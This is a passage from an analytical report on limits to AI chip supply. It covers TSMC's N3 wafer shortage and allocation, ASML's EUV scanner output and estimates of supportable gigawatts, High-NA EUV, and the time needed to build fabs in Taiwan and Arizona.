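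The October 2026 results are a better guide, because TSMC had by then tried to discount unrealistic orders. It had sent staff to check construction and power supply at American data centres and reviewed the cloud companies' finances. It still found demand above supply and expected 2027 to be tighter than 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*. TSMC also raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth from slightly above 40% in July to 44% (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). Its October revenue was 59.7% higher than a year earlier, according to UA.News' *TSMC revenue rose nearly 60% in October*, which cites CNBC.

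### Why TSMC had too little capacity

A fab takes two to three years to build, so N3 capacity in 2026 depends mostly on what TSMC decided in 2023 and 2024. Its capital spending fell in both years. As Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* describes, spending had risen sharply in 2021, during the pandemic chip shortage, and then stayed roughly flat. In 2025 it rose 37% to $41 billion, passing its earlier peak almost three years after the release of ChatGPT.

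TSMC also used to set a target capacity for each node and add nothing once it reached the target. This suited the phone market, where makers move to the newest node every few years and demand for the older one normally levels off. It was a poor fit for AI accelerators, whose orders for N3 arrived just as phone makers were starting to leave. 박 reports that TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year, far below the present growth in demand for accelerators.

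TSMC has abandoned that policy for N3 and is building more fabs for the node, but none of them will reach volume production before 2027. In the meantime, it is converting 5-nanometre machines to N3. It can't convert all of them, because Nvidia will still ship more Blackwell than Rubin chips in 2026 and Blackwell needs 5-nanometre-class wafers. TSMC seems to have avoided cutting 5-nanometre output so far. The node's share of wafer revenue fell from 36% to 28%, but its implied revenue stayed at about $13 billion a quarter.

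Chiam and colleagues say that a lack of cleanroom space prevents TSMC from adding more N3 capacity quickly, and that supply will fall short of demand for two years from March 2026. Wei gave a similar timetable in January, saying that the year's investment would contribute almost nothing in 2026 and a little in 2027, and that TSMC was really spending for 2028 and 2029.

### How TSMC divides the wafers

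Nvidia got its large share mainly by ordering early. Patel says it offered orders it could not cancel or return, and possibly deposits, well before Google or Amazon did. TSMC also confirmed that Nvidia had secured enough memory and circuit boards to match the orders. Google and Amazon had delays with some of their chips, which made their forecasts less convincing.

Google's experience shows how a delay of a few months can leave a company short of chips. In Patel's account, Google's planned TPU volumes rose several times within six weeks in the third quarter of 2025, largely because Anthropic wanted to buy about a million TPU v7 chips. The rise was so sudden that Google had to explain it to TSMC. Demand for Google's own AI products then rose too, and Google asked for more capacity. TSMC replied that it was sold out and could perhaps add 5–10% for 2026. Google now has to fill some of its data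 centres with Nvidia GPUs, even though its own chips would suit it better.

A million TPU v7 chips would need some 73,000 wafers, less than half a month of TSMC's N3 output, since Chiam and colleagues' figures imply about 14 chips per wafer. Even that many wafers are hard to find once other customers have booked the whole year. Patel calls his account a narrative pieced together from supply-chain data, and neither Google nor TSMC has published its side of the negotiations.

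Patel also thinks that TSMC favours steady business over fast-growing business. Amazon's Graviton server processors and Trainium accelerators both use N3, and he says TSMC is keener to supply wafers for Graviton. It also prefers AMD's processors to its GPUs. Demand for server processors grows more slowly but is less likely to collapse, so a cautious foundry supplies them first and leaves the remaining wafers for accelerators. Consumer chips don't seem to get the same priority. Chiam and colleagues say that AI customers have clear priority over phone and PC customers, because AI chips' large dies and complex packaging bring in more money.

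In April, Wei said TSMC does not "pick-and-choose or play favorites" among customers. This is consistent with Nvidia's advantage, since Nvidia would also have received the most if TSMC had filled firm orders in the sequence they arrived. Wei's statement is harder to reconcile with Patel's account, which is the main evidence that TSMC preferred Graviton to Trainium.

Customers' shares of TSMC's wafers can still change during a shortage. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity, but that Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, had won more N3 wafers after taping out more AI chips. In the March interview, Patel's host recalled SemiAnalysis figures showing Nvidia with over 70% of N3 capacity by 2027. If that recollection is right and AI as a whole takes 86%, all other AI chip designers together would get about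 16%.

Price does less to determine who gets wafers than in most shortages. TSMC has not raised prices until demand matched supply, though the memory makers have come closer to doing so. Patel said in March that TSMC was not raising prices. TechNode later reported an increase of up to 15%, which weakens that claim but is still small compared with the rises in memory prices. Because some customers would pay more than TSMC charges, it has to allocate wafers in other ways, and customers benefit from committing early.

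Restraint on price may serve TSMC's long-term interest, because customers who feel exploited have more reason to help Intel or Samsung become real alternatives. Wei said in October that TSMC's earning power has no ceiling, but that the company helps customers succeed before realising its own value, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產* (2026). Supply-chain sources quoted by Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, instead interpreted the October call as an increasingly open assertion of bargaining power. Even with this restraint, TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter.

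### How many accelerators phone wafers could provide

Phone chips are the largest remaining use of N3 wafers that AI chips might displace. Chiam and colleagues estimate that phone makers will use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, and calculate what would happen if TSMC used some of these for accelerators instead.

| Share of phone wafers moved | Wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | or extra TPU v7 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
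| 5% | about 22,000 | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million |
| 25% | about 109,000 | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million |

The larger case works out at only six or seven Rubin GPUs per wafer. About 20 would seem possible with a 70% yield, since a wafer holds roughly 60 dies of the largest size and each GPU uses two. Chiam and colleagues don't show their calculation, but they have probably allowed for the Vera processors and networking chips in each Rubin system, which also need N3 wafers.

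Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin systems needs about 55,000 N3 wafers, and he expects American data centres to add roughly 20 gigawatts in 2026. Taking a quarter of all phone wafers, or 109,000, would therefore supply about two gigawatts, about a tenth of that expansion.

The accelerators would also need memory and packaging. A Rubin GPU carries about 288 gigabytes of HBM, so 0.7 million of them would need about 200 million gigabytes. That is about 5% of all HBM demand for 2026, as estimated by Chiam and colleagues, and HBM suppliers have already sold out. Some of the extra wafers could become finished dies that can't be used until more memory is available.

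A shift of this kind was plausible in March. Phone companies had placed orders expecting sales to grow by a few per cent, but SemiAnalysis saw signs of a fall of a little over 10%, because expensive memory was raising phone prices. The difference is around 15% of phone volume, between the two cases in the table. The number of N3 wafers released could be smaller than this suggests, because N3 chips go mainly into expensive phones, whose buyers can better absorb a price rise.

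TSMC's results don't show whether phone makers used fewer N3 wafers. Its phone revenue fell by 11% in the first quarter and 4% in the second, then rose by 10% in the third. The rise coincided with growing shipments of N2 chips, which went mostly to Apple, so phone makers could have bought more from TSMC overall while using fewer N3 wafers.

### Is TSMC's caution the real limit?

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, blames the shortage on TSMC's reluctance to invest. He points to its flat spending after 2021, when the company "didn't buy the hype" about AI. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta all reported in late 2025 that they had more demand for computing than they could meet. Cloud companies told Wei that they had arranged their power supplies years ahead and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck.

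Thompson attributes this reluctance to the different risks that TSMC and its customers face. TSMC pays for idle fabs if it builds too many, but if it builds too few, the cloud companies lose most of the revenue they might have earned, and TSMC keeps them as customers because they have nowhere else to go. Asking TSMC to build more means asking it to accept a risk it has already declined. Thompson concludes that only competition would change its behaviour, since TSMC would then lose business to Samsung or Intel whenever it built too little.

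The case for caution is that most of a foundry's expenses come from buildings and machines it has already bought, whose cost it must write off whether or not they are making chips. Excess capacity also pushes prices down for years. Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about the budget of $52–56 billion and that careless investment would be a "big disaster". Thompson accepts that TSMC is behaving rationally.

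At TSMC's present profits, the loss from a single bad year of investment looks survivable on its own. If the company spent $62 billion in 2026, wrote it off over five years and got no use from any of it, the cost would be about $12 billion a year. That would reduce operating profit by roughly 11%, based on third-quarter profit of $27 billion, or about $110 billion at an annual rate. But new fabs would most likely stand idle because AI demand had fallen, in which case many existing fabs would lose orders too. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, accounts for 68% of TSMC's revenue.

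Investors take this danger seriously. 박 reports that shares in Asian chip companies fell sharply before the October results because of worries about interest rates, data-centre funding and calls to slow AI development. TSMC's own shares fell on the day of the results, despite record profits.

Thompson's account best fits 2023 and 2024, when TSMC cut its spending even though Nvidia's sales were already soaring. But packaging was still the limit on accelerators then, so TSMC had less reason to expect a wafer shortage than hindsight suggests. Customers were cautious too. Google didn't ask for its large increase until the second half of 2025, too late for TSMC to build a fab that would produce wafers in 2026.

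TSMC's statements since early 2026 suggest that more willingness to spend would now add only limited capacity, because its suppliers cannot deliver enough equipment. Wei said in June that the machines for making advanced chips were in short supply, and that equipment makers blamed component shortages (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In October TSMC again described equipment supply as tight.

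In July, however, TSMC said it worked with toolmakers well in advance and did not "foresee any bottlenecks" to its expansion plans, though it may have already fitted those plans to the machines it expected to get. In October it raised its revenue forecast but left its capital budget at $60–64 billion, which could reflect either caution or a lack of machines to buy.

TSMC spent $11.1 billion, $15.7 billion and $13.8 billion in the first three quarters of the year, or $40.6 billion in total. To reach its budget, it would have to spend between $19.4 billion and $23.4 billion in the fourth, well above any earlier quarter of the year. If it falls short while customers are still asking for wafers, late equipment deliveries would be a likely reason, though the timing of payments can also move several billion dollars from one quarter to the next.

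TSMC's budget for 2027 will be better evidence of whether caution is limiting supply. Analysts' forecasts average about $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion, according to 张. A small increase while toolmakers had machines to sell would support Thompson's argument that caution is the limit. A large increase followed by little extra output would suggest that the limits are equipment and construction.

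There are also early signs of the competition that Thompson wants. Samsung has won some of Tesla's chip orders and begun making a data-centre chip for Nvidia, and Apple is talking to other foundries, according to SemiAnalysis. But moving a chip to a new foundry takes years, so these projects can't relieve the N3 shortage of 2026. Wei told investors in October that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others, and announced another N3 fab in Tainan, due to start volume production in the first half of 2028.

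## EUV scanners as a limit on output by 2030

Every new fab for N3 or a later node needs EUV scanners. In his March 2026 interview, Patel argued that ASML's output of these machines will become the main limit on AI computing by 2028 or 2029. He estimated that in 2030 the world's scanners could support production of new AI systems that together draw about 200 gigawatts of electrical power.

### How an EUV scanner works

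Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. The best older lithography machines use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. To produce EUV light, ASML's machines fire microscopic droplets of tin into a vacuum chamber, 60,000 a second in current machines, and hit each droplet with three laser pulses. The first two pulses spread and shape the droplet, and the third turns it into plasma, a hot gas of charged particles that gives off EUV light.

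Almost every material absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the light has to travel through a vacuum, and scanners use mirrors instead of lenses. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes mirrors with more than 100 layers. It also reports that the first prototype, released in 2010, produced one watt of EUV light, far too little for volume production. The strongest sources in use today produce 600 watts.

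The mirrors direct the light onto the mask, which reflects the pattern for one layer of the chip towards the wafer. The machine prints one small area at a time by moving the mask and the wafer in opposite directions, then shifts the wafer and prints the next area. According to Patel, the stages that carry the mask and the wafer accelerate at about nine times the force of gravity, yet each layer has to line up with the one below to within about three nanometres. One trip of a wafer through the scanner is called a pass.

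### Why ASML can't quickly build more

The light source comes from San Diego, the stage that holds the mask from Connecticut, and the wafer stage and optics from Europe. ASML had 5,100 suppliers in 2025, according to its *Strategic report*. The German optics company Zeiss, the only maker of the mirrors, is probably the hardest to replace. A longform.social summary of ASML's annual report says that a second supplier would not make economic sense. It also says that Zeiss owed ASML €1.9 billion at the end of 2025, in loans meant to finance Zeiss's investment.

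Patel thinks each scanner contains about 18 mirrors, so 65 scanners a year would need roughly 1,200 mirrors. That is too few for mass production, but a small workshop could not quickly add that much output. He guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss make the mirrors, all of them highly specialised.

Assembly adds many months. ASML builds and tests each scanner in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer in pieces, then reassembles and retests it. In the Financial Times' *ASML chief warns EU against directing chip supplies*, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says that building a factory in Europe takes about four years because of planning rules and permits. He also mentions the time needed to find and train staff and to expand the supply network.

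AI companies could easily afford more scanners, but paying more wouldn't give Zeiss more trained staff next year. Patel puts the cost of the scanners needed for a gigawatt of AI systems at $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for the systems themselves.

ASML expects to make about 65 standard EUV scanners in 2026, up from 44 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). The increase is partly possible because ASML prepared for a surge. It could meet only about half of demand at the peak of the pandemic boom, and it then set up extra capacity to use when needed, as van Gerven (2026) reports in *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*.

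An older target also suggests that ASML had spare capacity. SemiAnalysis' *ASML Dilemma* cites a plan to ship 90 EUV scanners a year by 2025, twice what ASML shipped. The shortfall more likely came from weak orders than from an inability to build, since output rose quickly once orders came. ASML can also make the increases it plans for 2027 and 2028 in its existing cleanrooms, according to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). The four-year wait for a new factory would matter only for growth beyond those increases.

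### Patel's calculation

Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems requires about 55,000 wafers on N3, 6,000 on a 5-nanometre process and 170,000 of DRAM. He then counts the EUV passes needed to make them.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Passes for N3 wafers | 55,000 × 20 EUV layers | 1.1 million |
| Passes for 5-nm and DRAM wafers | Patel's estimate | about 0.9 million |
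| Passes per gigawatt | 1.1 million + 0.9 million | about 2 million |
| Passes per scanner per year | 75 wafers an hour × 8,760 hours × 90% uptime | about 590,000 |
| Scanners per gigawatt | 2 million ÷ 590,000 | about 3.5 |
| Gigawatts per year in 2030 | 700 scanners ÷ 3.5 | 200 |

The division gives 3.4, which Patel rounds up. He doesn't break down the 0.9 million passes, but a 5-nanometre wafer has about 13 EUV layers, which leaves about five for each DRAM wafer. A gigawatt therefore needs about two scanners at TSMC and nearly one and a half at the memory makers for a year.

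The wafer count looks plausible. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply six or seven Rubin GPUs per N3 wafer and about 360,000 GPUs per gigawatt. That is about 2.8 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of processors, networking and cooling. A rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs draws 120 kilowatts, or 1.7 kilowatts per GPU before cooling, and Rubin chips use more power. This only checks consistency, since both sets of figures come from SemiAnalysis.

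Patel starts with the 250 to 300 scanners already installed and adds 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to about 100 in 2030. He concludes that OpenAI's goal of a gigawatt a week is feasible, because 52 gigawatts would be only about a quarter of what the scanners could support that year. But Elon Musk wants to launch 100 gigawatts a year into space by 2028 or 2029, and Patel thinks Anthropic and Google each need about as much as OpenAI. Together, the four would need about 256 gigawatts a year, more than the scanners could support even if they made only AI chips.

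### Why wafers run out before scanners

If all of TSMC's mid-2026 N3 capacity of up to 175,000 wafers a month went into Rubin systems, it would be enough for about 38 gigawatts a year, at 55,000 wafers per gigawatt. On Patel's figures, making those systems, including their memory, would take about 130 EUV scanners, which is about half the number that already exist.

To reach 200 gigawatts a year, TSMC would need around 920,000 wafers a month on N3 or a similar node, more than five times its present N3 capacity. Most of the additional capacity would have to come from factories that don't exist yet. ASML's CEO, Christophe Fouquet, said in May 2026 that chip manufacturing seemed to be the biggest bottleneck and that ASML had kept up with its customers "pretty well" so far (*ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet on his company's monopoly*, 2026).

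The supply of scanners can still slow the building of new capacity well before all existing scanners are in full use. Those scanners are spread among many companies and mostly committed to other work, so a new fab needs new ones. Krish Sankar, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, estimates that TSMC could get 38 of the 88 EUV scanners ASML makes in 2027, but needs about 45 (LaPedus, 2026, *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*).

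ASML became less confident during 2026. After its 2025 results, it said there was "plenty of time" to deal with demand for 2027, according to Futurum Group's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings*. In April, Fouquet told shareholders that ASML would avoid becoming the bottleneck "by all possible means". RTTNews' *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026) reports that by October the company expected its planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand. Talk of scarcity can help a company negotiate prices, but this statement also meant that ASML might miss its own public goal. The scanner shortage could therefore start slowing new fabs a year or more before Patel expected.

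### How well the assumptions hold

#### The number of scanners

In July, ASML (2026) said it would raise its capacity for standard EUV scanners by 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. In October it began to consider more than that.

| Year | Patel's forecast, March 2026 | ASML's plan, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 70 | about 65 |
| 2027 | 80 | about 85 |
| 2028 | not given | about 110, if the second increase goes ahead |
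| 2030 | about 100 | not announced |

ASML may therefore pass Patel's figure for 2030 two years early. If it makes 110 scanners a year from 2028 to 2030 and fabs retire none, the fleet will reach 730 to 780.

But scanners delivered in 2030 will add little to that year's output of accelerators. After a scanner is delivered for a new production line, it takes more than a year for the line's chips to reach shops, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. If only scanners delivered by the end of 2029 are counted, the total is 620 to 670. Patel's 700 falls between this range and the one that includes 2030 deliveries, so the number of scanners is one of his safer assumptions.

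#### Wafers per hour

Scanner speed is much less certain. Patel assumes 75 wafers an hour, while ASML rates its current model, the NXE:3800E, at 230 and the previous model at 160. If all 700 scanners exposed 230 wafers an hour for 90% of the year, they could support about 635 gigawatts.

Patel doesn't explain the gap, though he says he ignored improvements in speed to keep the calculation simple. Rated speeds apply under standard conditions. Layers that need more light take longer, and a scanner also stands idle when wafers arrive late from another machine.

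Production figures suggest that 75 wafers an hour is closer to current practice. Epoch AI estimated 2025 production at 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced logic wafers, which at 13 to 20 passes each needed 42 to 70 million passes. If half of the 250 to 300 scanners did this work, each averaged 35 to 70 wafers an hour. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because some of those scanners arrived during the year and others were used for research. Half is a guess, but TSMC alone buys nearly half of new scanners, so the logic makers' share is unlikely to be much smaller.

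If part of the gap is idle time, fabs could process more wafers on their existing scanners by removing delays elsewhere on the line. Newer machines will also be faster. Tom's Hardware reports that the NXE:3800F, due in early 2027, will process up to 260 wafers an hour. ASML expects about 330 by 2030, according to Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output* (2026).

Customers can also buy upgrades for installed scanners, which add capacity faster than new machines or new fabs. In the third quarter of 2026, ASML's revenue from service and upgrades was about €400 million above its forecast, largely because of demand for upgrades that raise output. Raising the average output of 700 scanners from 75 to 100 wafers an hour would add as much capacity as 233 more scanners at the old rate, which would take more than two years to build at 110 a year. The gain depends on whether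 the etching, deposition and inspection machines can keep up.

#### The share left for other products

Reaching 200 gigawatts would require every scanner to be used for AI hardware, which Patel acknowledges won't happen. By his figures, the 20 gigawatts that American data centres are adding in 2026 would need about 70 scanners, roughly a quarter of the fleet. This estimate is rough because many of those systems use Blackwell chips rather than Rubin, and because it leaves out other countries.

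AI's share will probably rise, but phones, PCs and ordinary servers will still need advanced chips and DRAM. Memory makers already accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter, and only some of the memory they make with that equipment will go into AI systems.

#### Changes in chip design

Future chips may need more passes. Memory makers are adding EUV layers as they move to newer DRAM processes, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a summary of ASML's July call. Three more EUV layers on each DRAM wafer would add half a million passes per gigawatt and reduce the 200 gigawatts to about 160. The number of EUV layers can also fall, as it did between N3B and N3E.

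Gigawatts are also an imperfect measure of how much the limit matters, because they measure electrical power rather than computing. If a later chip does twice as much computing per watt and needs the same number of passes per gigawatt, the same scanners will support twice as much computing.

#### The calculation with two changes

Scanner speed and AI's share of the fleet could change the result most. The table below keeps Patel's 700 scanners and 2 million passes per gigawatt, and shows the effect of raising the average speed by a third, giving AI half of the fleet, or both. The first row is slightly above Patel's 200 gigawatts because it uses an unrounded number of scanners per gigawatt.

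| Wafers per hour | AI's share of scanners | Gigawatts per year |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 100% | 207 |
| 100 | 100% | 276 |
| 75 | 50% | 103 |
| 100 | 50% | 138 |

The last row seems the most realistic, though both changes are only reasonable guesses. It would still allow almost seven times the 20 gigawatts that American data centres are adding in 2026. Additions would have to grow by more than 60% a year to reach that limit by 2030. Scanners could become the main limit by then, but only if fabs, packaging, memory and power supplies all keep up with that growth.

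### Older nodes as a fallback

The host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested going back to 7-nanometre chips, which fabs can make without EUV by using DUV machines to print the finest layers in several coarser passes, as Chinese fabs do now. He pointed out that Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, while the B100 performs a little over 1,000 trillion. If newer nodes account for only part of that threefold gain, old fabs might provide another 50 or 100 gigawatts of useful capacity.

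Patel replied that these figures understate the difference, because large models run on many chips at once. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, split its model across 160 GPUs to serve its users. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips and about a tenth of that between racks. Each chip made on a less advanced node has less computing power, so more of the data has to cross the slow links between chips.

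As evidence, he compared Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips. When they run DeepSeek's model or Kimi K2.5 at 100 tokens (pieces of text) a second, Blackwell performs about 20 times better, although its raw calculating speed is only two or three times higher.

This example supports Patel's point about communication, but it is weak evidence against older nodes. He says that Hopper and Blackwell use the same process node, so the improvement must have come from design and networking. A new 7-nanometre chip could adopt some of those changes. Huawei already joins two dies in one package to make up for its older process. Patel answers that designers can do the same with 3-nanometre dies, which is true but doesn't help a company that can't get 3-nanometre dies. He accepts that AI companies may turn to older nodes if computing becomes valuable enough to justify the higher cost and power use.

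The host's estimate of the extra capacity also looks too high. He guessed that 7-nanometre capacity is similar to N3's, which he put at about 150,000 wafers a month. Even if a gigawatt of 7-nanometre chips took no more wafers than a gigawatt of Rubin, that would support only 33 gigawatts a year, and each gigawatt would provide less computing power than one of Rubin. The chips would also still need HBM, which is a type of DRAM, and Patel's figures imply that DRAM accounts for about 40% of a gigawatt's EUV passes.

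TSMC is using its older lines mainly to support newer nodes. According to 张, it told investors in October that it was shifting capacity between N7, N5 and N3.

### High-NA EUV

ASML's newest scanners, called High-NA, use the same light as standard EUV scanners but collect it over a wider angle. This raises their numerical aperture, a measure of how fine a pattern the optics can print, from 0.33 to 0.55. The research centre imec has used one to print lines 8 nanometres wide in a single exposure, according to its *High NA EUV lithography*. A High-NA scanner could finish a layer in one pass when a standard scanner would need several.

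Intel was the first to use High-NA EUV in a high-volume logic product. It prints certain layers of some of its Panther Lake PC processors with High-NA scanners, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Intel says its existing machines now produce more because it can print those layers on either type of scanner. Samsung plans to use High-NA for DRAM in 2028.

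ASML and TSMC jointly announced in September that TSMC will wait until 2030 to adopt High-NA EUV scanners (ASML, 2026). Wei told investors that the machines would by then be mature and cheap enough for volume production. For now, TSMC prefers to get as much as possible from its existing EUV scanners, according to Techzine's *ASML expects first High-NA EUV-based chips within a few months* (2026).

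High-NA scanners are awkward for making accelerators because, with today's 6-inch masks, they print only half the area of a standard EUV scanner at a time. A die as large as an accelerator's has to be stitched together from two exposures. TSMC, Samsung, Intel and ASML plan to move to 12-inch masks, which would remove the need for stitching. The move could raise the scanners' output by 40%, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026). But the companies expect a pilot line for the masks only by 2031 and production by 2033.

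High-NA scanners will therefore add very little to TSMC's output of accelerators in 2030. Each one can cost up to $400 million, and building them may slow growth in the number of standard scanners if it takes up Zeiss specialists who could otherwise work on those.

### New light sources and China's EUV programme

A brighter light source raises output because each exposure takes less time. In February 2026, ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt source. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) explains that it uses stronger laser pulses, shapes the droplets more efficiently and raises their number from 60,000 to 100,000 a second. ASML expects the source to be ready for production by 2030 and output to eventually reach 400 to 500 wafers an hour. In 2030, most of the world's scanners will still be older models, so average speed will depend more on how many of those have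 been upgraded.

At least three companies, Substrate, Tau Systems and xLight, are working on other ways to produce EUV light. Van Gerven notes that if power is no longer a limit, they will have to offer something else, such as lower running costs or fewer interruptions. A new light source alone would do little to increase the number of scanners, since each would still need mirrors from Zeiss and the same precise stages.

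China has a stronger reason to build a complete scanner, because export controls stop its chipmakers from buying ASML's EUV machines. Patel says all of its 7- and 14-nanometre production relies on ASML's DUV machines. He is confident that China will make its own DUV machines by 2030, perhaps 100 a year, though he calls that number "a shot in the dark". He also expects it to have working EUV scanners by then, but not to make many.

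ASML's history supports that caution, since the company released its first prototype in 2010 and took eight more years to ship its first system for volume production. Chinese engineers may move faster because they know which approach works, but they also have to replace suppliers such as Zeiss. Any scanners they build before 2030 would probably go to Chinese fabs, so they would not ease a shortage at TSMC.

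## Building factories: TSMC in Taiwan and Arizona, and the Terafab project

Most of the EUV scanners that ASML ships between now and 2030 will go into fabs that chipmakers haven't finished yet. Estimates of how long a new fab takes range from under two years to five. Much of the disagreement comes from people starting and stopping the count at different points.

### The stages of building a fab

Before construction starts, a chipmaker has to find a site, design the fab and get permits. According to VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), the site needs, among other things, stable ground, reliable electricity, skilled workers nearby and about five million gallons of water a day.

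The construction company JE Dunn divides the building work into three phases. Contractors first put up the shell and the main utilities. They then install the systems that carry ultrapure water, gases and filtered air to where each machine will connect. In the last phase, they bring in and connect the production machines, which the industry calls tools. Engineers then qualify the tools by running test wafers to show that each one gives the results the process requires.

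Building a large modern fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work, according to Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, a company that has worked on nearly 300 fabs. The fab he described, at an industry symposium reported by Semiconductor Digest, has a cleanroom of 40,000 square metres and 2,000 tools, each with about 50 connections for power, gases and other supplies. It costs more than $20 billion, of which the building accounts for $4–6 billion and the tools for most of the rest.

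| Stage | Rough duration | What can happen at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Design and permits | about 8 months in the US | early tool orders, some official reviews |
| Shell and main utilities | 12–18 months | tool orders |
| Cleanroom and process systems | 6–12 months | tool installation in finished areas |
| Tool delivery | ordered 18–24 months ahead | all of the construction work |
| Tool installation and qualification | 6–12 months | cleanroom work elsewhere in the fab |
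| Ramp to full output | 1–2 years | installation of more tools |

iFactory's *Semiconductor Fab Greenfield Planning* gives the three ranges for construction and installation. iFactory sells planning software and gives no source for the ranges, so they are only a guide. The lead time for tools comes from Entegris' *End-to-End Manufacturing Excellence*, a supplier's summary of an industry panel. The figure for the ramp comes from C.C. Wei's remarks to TSMC's investors. The eight months for design and permits is the gap between two American averages, explained below.

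iFactory's three ranges would add up to between 24 and 42 months if builders finished each phase before starting the next. VerWey found that 635 new fabs built around the world between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days, or about 22 months, from the start of construction to the start of production. Many of those fabs were smaller and simpler than a modern one, and builders also save time by overlapping the phases.

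Ordering tools before the building is finished is the most important overlap, because they take a year and a half to arrive. Some official reviews can also run during construction. NIST, the American agency that handled subsidies for new fabs, published a draft environmental assessment of TSMC's Arizona site in May 2024 (NIST, 2024), when TSMC was already installing tools in its first fab there.

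Other steps have to wait for earlier ones. A tool can't go into a cleanroom until the room holds filtered air at a slightly higher pressure than its surroundings, which keeps dust out. Pipework depends on the list of tools, so a late change to that list can force contractors to redo work. Qualification takes at least three to four months, the time one wafer needs to pass through the whole process.

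### Two to three years, or three to five

In his March 2026 interview, Dylan Patel said a fab takes two to three years to build. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three to five years. Patel's range matches Wei's estimate for construction alone, and the report's matches Wei's total, which includes the ramp, so the two figures may differ only because the report's also counts the ramp.

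The difference matters for forecasts of AI hardware, because a fab that starts volume production in early 2028 may not reach full output until 2029 or 2030. In the first months, it has only some of its tools and its yields may still be low. A forecast that assumes full output from the opening date would therefore count some accelerators one or two years too early.

The starting point also varies. VerWey counts from the start of construction and leaves out planning and permits. Wei's three to five years is the time a customer would wait after TSMC decided to build. An announcement is a less reliable starting point, since a company can prepare a site long before it tells investors.

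### Why American fabs take longer

Blaschitz said Exyte had seen a very large fab built in Taiwan in about 20 months, while American fabs take 38 months and European ones 34. He also said construction costs about twice as much in the United States, although the tools cost about the same everywhere.

The comparison may exaggerate the difference in speed. According to Semiconductor Digest, the 38 months run from permits and design to the first wafers. The report doesn't say where the 20 months start. VerWey's figures use the same start and end points in every country:

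| Country | 1990–2000 | 2010–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 665 days | 918 days |
| Taiwan | 610 days | 642 days |

In the more recent decade, American fabs took about 43% longer than Taiwanese ones, a gap of nine months. Exyte's 38 months minus VerWey's 918 days, or 30 months, leaves about eight months for design and permits. The two sources cover different fabs, so the eight-month figure is a rough estimate.

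Experts disagree about the causes. At the symposium, Blaschitz emphasised experience. He said Taiwanese drawings leave out half the details that Western ones contain because the builders do the same work every day. Entegris' summary of a later panel that included Blaschitz cites permits and regulation instead. Parts of Asia have standard codes for fab construction, while American and European authorities treat each fab as a special case.

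VerWey, who argues for regulatory reform, shows that American permits are slow. But permits seem to be only part of the problem, because in his data a nine-month gap remains after construction has begun. Some permits, such as those for unusual chemicals, can still cause delays at that stage, but the rest of the gap probably comes from a lack of practice. The number of new American fabs fell from 55 in the 1990s to 22 in the 2010s, so fewer builders had a chance to learn. McKinsey's *Strategies for building US semiconductor fabs* describes the shortage of welders, pipe fitters, electricians and carpenters as the greatest challenge, ahead of permits.

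VerWey's data are also limited to fabs on new sites, but TSMC often expands existing sites, where it already has roads, power, water and experienced contractors.

### TSMC's fabs in Arizona and Tainan

TSMC's first Arizona fab shows how a shortage of skilled workers can delay even an experienced company. Construction began in 2021, with production planned for 2024. In July 2023, TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, told investors that too few workers had the skills to install its most advanced equipment, and that production would slip to 2025. In April 2024, TSMC expected to start in the first half of 2025, according to AnandTech's *TSMC to Receive $6.6B Under US CHIPS Act*. It made up some of the lost time and began volume production at the end of 2024, about three and a half years after construction started.

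The second fab is ahead of its revised schedule but at least half a year behind the original one. When TSMC announced its plans for the fab in December 2022, it expected production in 2026. By 2024 the date was 2028. 张 reports that in October 2026, Wei said that construction was complete, that TSMC was moving in tools, and that production would start in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of the previous plan.

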